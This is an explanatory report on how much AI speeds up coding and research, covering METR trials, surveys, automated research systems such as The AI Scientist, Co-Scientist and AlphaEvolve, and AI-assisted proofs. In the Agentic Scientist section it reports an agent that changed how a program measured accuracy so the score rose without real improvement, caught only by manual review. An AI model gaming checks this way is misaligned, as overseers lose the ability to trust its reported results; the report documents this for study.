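METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied that kind of senior developer in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

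The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Before starting, they predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, this means they predicted about 46 minutes and later estimated 48, while the measured average was equivalent to 71.

METR's result was worse than the 2023 result, even though its developers had better models than the freelancers did. The METR developers' familiarity with their code helps explain the difference. A developer who has maintained a project for years often knows what to write before asking, so an assistant helps less. Its suggestions also have to fit a large body of existing code, with conventions that may not appear in any file. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) lists time spent reviewing and correcting suggestions among METR's own explanations. Senior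 developers also gained little in the field experiments.

The studies also measured different things. METR timed whole tasks, while the field experiments counted completed tasks, a number developers can raise by making each task smaller. The amount of code written is an even less reliable measure of progress. Ten of METR's developers finished tasks both with and without permission to use AI, and they wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use it.

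### Why the trial was hard to repeat

In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, both results are consistent with AI having no effect on how long tasks took.

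METR thinks the real speed-up was larger, because the trial missed many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. Some developers had become so unwilling to work without AI that they refused to join a study that would take it away for half their tasks. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting any job that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

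METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some of the same people. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others did something else while an agent worked, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken them. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up these developers by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

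One way to avoid this is to give everyone the same task, so that nobody can hold back tasks that suit AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the gain from using the newer model instead of the older one, not the total gain from using AI. Still, such a large difference between two models suggests that trials from 2023 or 2025 are a poor guide to how much assistants help people now.

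### What users report

Without a clean trial, researchers have relied on surveys. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording.

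A measured speed-up can overstate the value AI adds, because AI changes which tasks people take on. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the measured speed-up is huge. But the researcher would never have built it by hand, because it doesn't matter much to the project.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's trial measured a slowdown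 at about that time. The trial involved different people doing different work, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the difference is a reason to discount the figures for 2026.

Records of people's work with AI have a similar weakness. METR (2026) analyzed sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code in January, and estimated that it made those tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. The researcher who did the analysis treats these numbers as a loose upper limit on the true benefit, because they cover only the work people chose to give Claude Code.

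### Why faster coding does not speed up everything else

Amdahl's law describes how much faster a whole job gets when one part of it speeds up. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

If a research project takes 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of reading, planning and experiments, an assistant that makes coding ten times faster would cut the total from 100 hours to 55, making the project about 1.8 times faster. Making coding a hundred times faster would cut the total only to 50.5 hours. Even instant coding would leave the other 50 hours, so faster coding alone can never make the project more than twice as fast.

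This assumes that the researcher carries out the same project in the same way. When code is quicker to produce, people may use more of it, for example by running five versions of an analysis instead of spending a day working out which one is best. Kwa, a researcher at METR, models this with the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula. If coding and other work matter equally, the formula multiplies the square root of the amount of code by the square root of the amount of everything else. Ten times as much code then gives about 3.2 (√10) times as much research, well above Amdahl's limit.

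Which answer is closer to the truth depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is zero, code cannot replace any other work and Amdahl's law holds exactly, while if it is one, the result is Kwa's 3.2.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 in software development, which is much closer to Amdahl's case. With that value, a more general version of Kwa's formula gives an overall speed-up of about 2.0 in the example above. The estimate comes from data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The economists compared people who had started using AI tools with others who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Those who used autocomplete and both kinds of agent saved 180% more sets of changes to their code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only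 30% more finished versions of their software.

The study was not randomized, and some developers may have adopted the tools just as they were getting busier. That would inflate all of these numbers, but it would not obviously explain why they are so much smaller for finished software than for code. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found that new apps had become more common overall since mid-2025, but that people were not using new apps any more than before.

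Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a likely reason in records from 718 companies. After a company adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished tasks and projects showed no statistically significant increase, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews had become the bottleneck. They took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

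AI research may have more room to substitute code for other work. Kwa argues that the elasticity of substitution between the two is probably at least 0.5, given how fast code output has grown at Anthropic, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

Most scientists use AI for more than coding. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million research messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The time savings scientists report therefore cover much more than programming.

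The September 2026 study *AI in Science: Early Insights*, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom about their use of AI (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). Nearly half used it every day. On average, they reported saving almost seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research.

Scientists spend some of the time they save checking the AI's output. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter, or more than an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and it relied on self-reports, which proved inaccurate for METR's developers.

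In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), 41 of 210 scientists who program said the AI tools they had tried did not save them time. One explained that finding an error takes longer in code that someone else wrote.

Many of the 637 scientists also described a bottleneck like the one in software companies. About 44% said the main holdup in their research had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as running physical experiments or collecting data, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

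## How does a system that runs its own research work?

A research system has to choose its next job, unlike a coding assistant, which waits to be given one, so it needs a rule for telling promising ideas from poor ones. The best-known systems use three different rules. The AI Scientist uses language models to judge its experiments and papers. Google's Co-Scientist compares hypotheses in pairs. Google's AlphaEvolve runs every candidate program and scores the result. The rule largely determines which problems a system can work on and how much checking people have to do afterwards.

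### A pipeline that writes papers

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed the AI Scientist with academic researchers in Britain and Canada. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 version, which extends code that a person has written, and the 2025 version, which writes its own.

The user names an area of machine learning. A language model then proposes ideas, each with a title, a hypothesis and a plan for the experiments. The system keeps the ideas in an archive, and later ideas build on earlier ones. To check that an idea is new, the model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and drops the idea if it overlaps too much with an existing paper.

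The 2024 version then runs up to five experiments in order. If one crashes, a coding assistant reads the error message and tries up to four times to fix the problem. The 2025 version instead uses a tree search, which keeps every attempt so that it can return to any of them and continue from there in a different way.

Each node in the tree is one experiment, with its code, results and charts. The model writes a script and runs it. If the script crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it works, a second model that can read images inspects the charts, and the system also marks the node as buggy if a label is missing or an axis is misleading. The system then picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a fixed probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, a language model chooses the most promising working node based on its scores, its charts and how its training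 progressed. The system then writes an improved version of that node.

This search has four stages. The system gets a basic version working, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes components one at a time to see which mattered, a test called an ablation. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next. The system also repeats experiments with different random numbers to measure how much the results vary by chance.

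A model writes the paper from the experiment notes and searches for relevant work to cite. The image-reading model checks that the captions match the figures. The 2025 version takes between several hours and more than 15 hours to turn an idea into a finished paper.

### The Automated Reviewer

In the last step, a language model called the Automated Reviewer reviews the finished paper, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It writes five separate reviews and then, when prompted again, combines them into a decision to accept or reject the paper.

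Yamada and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference that publishes its decisions. They compared its results with a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. The reviewer reached 66% on papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training, and the human committees also reached 66%.

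| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with an acceptance | 48% | 83% |
| Agreed with a rejection | 83% | 48% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

The Automated Reviewer and the human committees make opposite mistakes. The reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human committees accepted about a sixth of the papers that their counterparts had rejected. Accepting bad papers is the more serious mistake when a system can produce papers in bulk. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers.

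The researchers then used the reviewer to grade papers that The AI Scientist wrote with different models. Scores rose steadily with the model's release date, and also when the tree search could run more experiments. Papers from the newest models came close to the standard of a conference workshop, a smaller meeting with lower acceptance standards than the main conference. The trend may partly reflect better writing, since the reviewer judges the paper and doesn't rerun the experiments.

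Human reviewers judged the system's work at an ICLR workshop in 2025, in a test the organizers had agreed to. The workshop invited papers on deep learning ideas that had failed to work. Sakana's researchers gave the system the workshop's theme and picked the most promising outputs at each stage, but did not edit them. They submitted three papers. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

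One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average above the acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it, as agreed in advance. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so one success in three is below the usual rate, even after people had selected the best work. The team judged that none of the papers would have met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32%.

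### From The AI Scientist to The Agentic Scientist

In October 2026 Sakana AI released a successor that hands each step to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix two weaknesses of earlier research systems. Those systems often just adjusted settings to raise a score, and they did not check closely whether the code tested the intended idea.

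The new system therefore separates planning from experimenting. One agent reads the earlier results and writes a contract with a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove, a list of steps and a checklist for judging the work. This agent may not run anything. A second agent carries out the contract within a fixed budget. Several of these pairs work in parallel and share their conclusions. When the search ends, the system runs ablations on the winning program and writes a paper that links its claims to the results behind them. Another agent looks for claims that go beyond the evidence.

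In one case study, the system received a published method and its code. The method turns a document into a small add-on for a language model, so the model can answer questions without rereading the document. Long documents need several add-ons, and merging them mixed up the facts. The system tried redesigning the network and changing its training, but neither helped much. It then found that choosing add-ons according to the question raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two smaller changes raised it to 98%. No approach that ignored the question got above 51.7%. The test used artificial documents with hidden four-digit numbers, so the fix may not work as well on real ones.

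A development version also contributed to a paper that the ALIFE 2026 conference on artificial life accepted as a talk. The paper extends Error Diffusion, an alternative to the standard way of training neural networks. People chose the topic and benchmarks and wrote rules to stop the system from secretly using the standard method. The system worked out how to apply Error Diffusion to problems with more than two categories and ran the experiments.

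The researchers then checked the code, results and references. They changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to say that the two perform on par. They removed citations that did not support the text and added the original work on Error Diffusion, which the system had left out. Before submission they inserted text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%. After the conference's reviews they inserted another 32.8% and deleted 15.6%. The acceptance, unlike the workshop result, is therefore evidence about people and software working together.

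Lange and colleagues also ran 70 projects without this kind of help, using 14 combinations of language model and agent software on five tasks. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software. Papers with better experimental results tended to get higher marks from the Automated Reviewer, but the correlation was only 0.44.

In a separate test, the system had to improve a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. In two of three runs with one model, the agent also changed how the program measured accuracy. The changed program scored the most common of several answers instead of a single answer, which raised the score without improving the training. The instructions had not forbidden this, and none of the automatic checks detected it. The researchers found it only when they reviewed the programs by hand.

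### A tournament of hypotheses

Most biological hypotheses cannot be scored by a program, and testing each one in a laboratory would take too long. Google's Co-Scientist first ranks them through simulated debate, so that people can test the highest-ranked ones. It is unrelated to Coscientist, an earlier system for chemistry.

A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, along with any constraints, such as which laboratory methods are available. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, built the system from several agents that all run on Google's Gemini models:

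- The Generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists.
- The Reflection agent criticizes them and searches the web to see whether they are plausible and new.
- The Ranking agent compares two hypotheses at a time and picks a winner.
- The Evolution agent improves the hypotheses.
- The Proximity agent works out which hypotheses are similar, and the Meta-review agent gives the others feedback on the results as a whole.

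The system turns wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. In the standard formula, a player rated A should beat a player rated B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. Suppose a game can move at most 32 points. If two hypotheses are both rated 1,200, the winner gains 16. A hypothesis rated 1,200 should beat one rated 1,400 about 24% of the time, so it gains about 24 points if it wins. If the favorite wins, it gains about 8.

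Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on 203 research goals and found that the ratings of its hypotheses kept rising as it used more compute. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, its hypotheses were eventually rated higher than those of other models from that time and the best guesses of the experts who had set the goals. But language models produce these ratings by comparing arguments, so a hypothesis can be rated higher because it is more convincing, even if it is no more likely to be true.

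Experts also ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other models on 11 of the goals. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36. The average across four ranked systems is always 2.5, so its lead was small. The experts gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

The laboratory tests are better evidence. In one, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five of its 30 top-ranked suggestions to test, and three slowed or killed leukemia cells in a dish. There was already some evidence for all three, and one, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial with seriously ill patients.

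The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukemia, and experts again chose which to test. Of three candidates, only KIRA6 had a clear effect. A concentration of 10 nanomolar halved the growth of one type of leukemia cell, compared with 180 for the noncancerous control cells. With a gap like this, a dose could harm the cancer while sparing noncancerous cells. But a second type of leukemia cell needed 144 nanomolar, and the other two needed 870 and 1,750, so KIRA6 was less effective on those two than on the noncancerous cells. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that it may work best against leukemias whose cells resemble stem cells.

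In another test, Co-Scientist proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Experts selected three, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already sold as a cancer treatment.

Researchers also tested Co-Scientist on a question they had already answered but not yet published. They had discovered how some pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance, packed in a virus-like shell, spread between very different species of bacteria. The shells can join up with tails from many different viruses, which lets them enter more kinds of bacteria. Co-Scientist received the question and a little background, and within two days it ranked the same explanation first. This is good evidence that it can find an unpublished answer. But the researchers already knew the answer when they wrote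 the question, and working out what to ask is often a large part of research.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that the issue is which level of claim such tests support. The leukemia experiments support the claim that certain drugs affect certain cells in a dish. Gottweis and colleagues stress that these results do not guarantee success in animals or patients.

### Programs that evolve

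AlphaEvolve avoids the problem of judging arguments by working only on questions that a computer can score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop modeled on natural selection. The user provides a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, which runs any candidate program and returns a score. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
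2. It shows these programs and their scores to a language model and asks for an improvement.
3. The model writes a change to the parent's code, which creates a child program.
4. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
5. The child goes into the database with its score.

Packing boxes makes a simple example. Each box holds 10 kg, and the aim is to use as few boxes as possible. The evaluator tries each program on two lists of items and counts the boxes. The starting program takes items in the order they arrive and puts each into the first box with room. Suppose the model writes three children:

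| Program | Items of 4, 5, 6 and 5 kg | Items of 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3 kg | Total boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent: take items as they come | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Child A: take the lightest first | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Child B: take the heaviest first | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Child C: throw away whatever does not fit in one box | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Child C has the best total but is useless because it doesn't put every item in a box. The evaluator must check for this to reject it. Without that check, Child C would become the ancestor of all later programs. With Child C rejected, Child B is the most likely parent for the next round. Child B can still be improved, because the second list fits into two boxes, each holding items of 4, 3 and 3 kg. A program that fills each box as full as possible before opening another would pack them this way, bringing the total down to four.

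Always choosing the best program can lead to a dead end, where no small change helps. AlphaEvolve's database therefore keeps good programs of different kinds and lets separate groups of programs develop side by side. To save compute, the evaluator can start with easy tests and give the harder ones only to programs that pass. A search typically takes thousands of requests to language models, whereas FunSearch, an earlier Google system, needed millions. When Novikov and colleagues made the model start from the same program every time, the results got clearly worse. Using only a small model also made them worse.

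The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which computers do constantly in graphics and AI. The school method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 grids that takes 7 instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case in 49. AlphaEvolve found a 4 × 4 method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. Some other methods already used fewer than 49, but they cannot be applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger grid. Applied repeatedly to an n × n grid, Strassen's method takes about n^2.807 multiplications and AlphaEvolve's takes about n^2.792.

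AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method by evolving a program that searches for such methods. Each method corresponds to a way of splitting a three-dimensional table of numbers into simple pieces, with one multiplication per piece, so the evaluator scored the program by how few pieces it needed. The evaluator also rounded the numbers to whole or half values so that the final method would be exact. The winning program resulted from 15 successive changes. It improved the best known methods for 14 sizes of matrix. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

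Google has also used AlphaEvolve to improve how its data centers assign jobs to machines. Each job needs a machine with enough processing power and memory, and if a machine runs out of one, whatever is left of the other goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula for choosing the machine, using a simulator based on past workloads as the evaluator. Google deployed the formula across all its data centers and found that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

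AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. It took days to do work that would normally have taken engineers months. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it slightly shortened the training of the next version of the model it runs on.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system was later used, among other things, to help design Google's next AI chips and to cut a DNA-reading program's errors by 30%. These results come from the company itself. The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

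### Google's system for scientific software

Scientists write many programs whose quality they can measure, such as programs that forecast an epidemic. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a system built to improve such programs. As in AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites code and a scorer rates the result, but ERA organizes the attempts as a tree. It also gives the model research ideas, such as summaries of published methods.

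To choose which program to rewrite next, ERA calculates a value for every program in the tree:

rank + c × (1/n) × √N / (1 + V)

ERA adds a program's rank, which depends on its score compared with the others, to a bonus for programs that the search has neglected. The bonus depends on the number of programs, the total number of visits to all of them, the number of visits to this program and its descendants, and a constant, c, that sets the bonus's size. With c = 1, 100 programs and 400 total visits, the bonus is 0.1 for a program with one visit and 0.01 for a program with 19. ERA can therefore leave a line of work that has stopped improving and go back to an older one.

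One task was to combine measurements of single cells from different laboratories. Each laboratory's equipment leaves its own pattern in the data, and the software has to remove these patterns without erasing real biological differences. ERA tried 87 ideas, and 40 beat every method on a public leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than the best published method, partly because it combined two existing methods. Of 55 such combinations, 29 beat every method on the leaderboard, compared with only one of the 12 ideas that came from Co-Scientist.

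ERA's forecasts of Covid-19 hospital admissions in the United States had an average error score of 26 over the 2024–25 season, compared with 29 for the official forecast, which combines the predictions of many expert teams. The researchers ran this test after the season ended, although each forecast used only earlier data. They also found 14 forecasting strategies that beat the official forecast, but that comparison covered only three weekly rounds.

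To test whether much of ERA's success came from the number of attempts it made, Aygün and colleagues compared it with asking a model for 1,000 programs and keeping the best. With only 128 attempts, ERA did better in nine of ten comparisons across five models and two tasks, though some of the differences were no larger than the normal variation between runs. Scores usually stop rising after 300 to 1,000 attempts.

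### What people still have to supply

AlphaEvolve and ERA need the most human work before a run starts, when someone has to turn the question into a score. In many areas of science nobody knows how to do this, and even when it is possible, it can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working with AlphaEvolve to discover constraints they had not thought to state. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the mathematical problems and advised on how to set them up. But a good evaluator leaves people with much less to check at the end.

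Co-Scientist can start from a short description, and scientists can add ideas or criticism as it works. Most of the human effort comes afterwards, when specialists choose which hypotheses to test and a laboratory runs the experiments. In the leukemia study, people discarded 25 of the 30 suggestions before testing any.

The AI Scientist can start with only a theme, but someone has to read its papers and check whether the code did what the text describes. With the Agentic Scientist, people do part of that work at the start by writing down what counts as a valid experiment. Its creators have also built an agent that drafts these instructions, including the scoring program, from a short research brief. The agent can handle simple tasks, such as packing circles into a square, but often needs a person's help with larger ones.

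## What have AI research systems discovered?

AI research systems have had their greatest successes in mathematics. In 2026 they proved or helped prove several famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. In biology and materials science they have found possible drugs, an unusual genetic pattern and recipes for compounds. These findings are smaller, and scientists dispute how new some of them are. Confirming them also requires experiments, whereas a computer can check every step of a proof.

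### Zeros of the zeta function

For a number s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the infinite sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have two parts, like the coordinates of a point on a map. The function equals zero at some of these points, and the positions of the zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from a well-understood set, all the zeros lie on one vertical line, called the critical line.

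There are infinitely many zeros, so nobody can check them all one by one. By 2020, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them lie on the line. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised this minimum to 67.2%.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (agents that another agent starts and instructs). The subagents wrote hundreds of programs, ran thousands of numerical checks on known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "believe in yourself".

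The main agent gave one subagent a method to develop. The subagent's transcript, in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), shows that it found the method did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested.

The final proof combines a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent work by other mathematicians. Claude set up an object in which zeros on the line correspond to positive values and zeros off it to negative ones. It then used an inequality involving the sum of the values and the sum of their squares. For example, if some numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of the numbers must be positive, because 10²/20 = 5.

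Two Anthropic mathematicians confirmed the argument, and Claude worked with another employee to formalize it in Lean. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that a separate proof later established the same bounds by a different method.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth could "blow up", meaning reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

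The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. Versions A and B are that the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. Versions C and D are that a blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on it.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent several years constructing blowups in fluids driven by an outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes their method as an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved flow. Tao (2026) explains that broad, slowly varying motion amplifies small, rapidly varying motion until the small motion takes over, and then the next layer does the same at a finer scale. By 2023 the pair had produced a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. But adding up the layers made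 the outside force rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on this obstacle for about a year as a private collaboration. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and in August 2026 they obtained an Euler blowup with a smooth force and verified it in Lean.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of what came next. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. They also tried some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents surprised them by solving one of these, Euler blowup with no outside force, in about 50 hours.

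The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. They used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the start, and another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

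The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin. Its center shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite even as its speed grows without limit. According to OpenAI, people wrote none of the mathematics, but they chose the problem, redirected the agents when one direction looked promising and organized the exchange of ideas. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work.

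OpenAI released a written proof alongside the Lean version. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two do not correspond. The theorem still holds, because Lean checked a complete proof of it, but that check does not cover the written proof, which is the one people would learn from.

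On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge made heavy use of AI to prove a stronger result, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. They used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao (2026) outlines this strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

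### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their forced Euler result late on September 7, twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement and earlier than they had planned. Both sides agree that rumors about the pair's work prompted OpenAI's effort, but they disagree about whether the work itself could have helped OpenAI's model.

The pair had been putting their drafts into Codex, so Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes his account, in which OpenAI told him that the model "did not look up user data" but did not answer when he asked again about training. Buckmaster added that he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used the data.

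OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It initially wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later, it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the project.

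Some of the evidence favors OpenAI. Its Euler proof needs no outside force, unlike the one that Buckmaster and Alpöge had at the time, and the company says the proofs differ significantly. Its agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have learned Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach from published papers. But the timing does not rule out influence, because OpenAI began training the new model on August 28, after Buckmaster and Alpöge had their Euler proof. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to check the company's account of what it contained.

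The rumor may have helped in a simpler way. A company deciding where to spend millions of dollars on compute benefits from hearing that a problem may be within reach.

OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge reached the forced Euler result first, and says it offered them a joint announcement. There is less disagreement about the earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.

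### Unique Games and the Riemann hypothesis

In October, OpenAI released hundreds more results at once. Torres reports 377, most of them from a single prompt, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706.

That month OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean. The conjecture is about problems that are too hard to solve exactly at large sizes, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A standard fast method always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture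 for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction and so goes beyond the zeta proof, which combined known results.

On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalization to a family of similar functions. He had guided Claude through months of attempts. According to his account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he had Claude start with a simpler setting, then directed it to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a crucial suggestion.

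The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written. Alpöge did not publish a paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody can read a proof of that length in a reasonable time, so confidence in it depends on software. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks that volunteers finished within a day:

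1. They confirmed that the statement was right. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a version of the hypothesis that experts had reviewed.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own and got the same output.
3. Two separate programs compared the theorem that Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched. This guards against a changed definition that makes a theorem trivially true.
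4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

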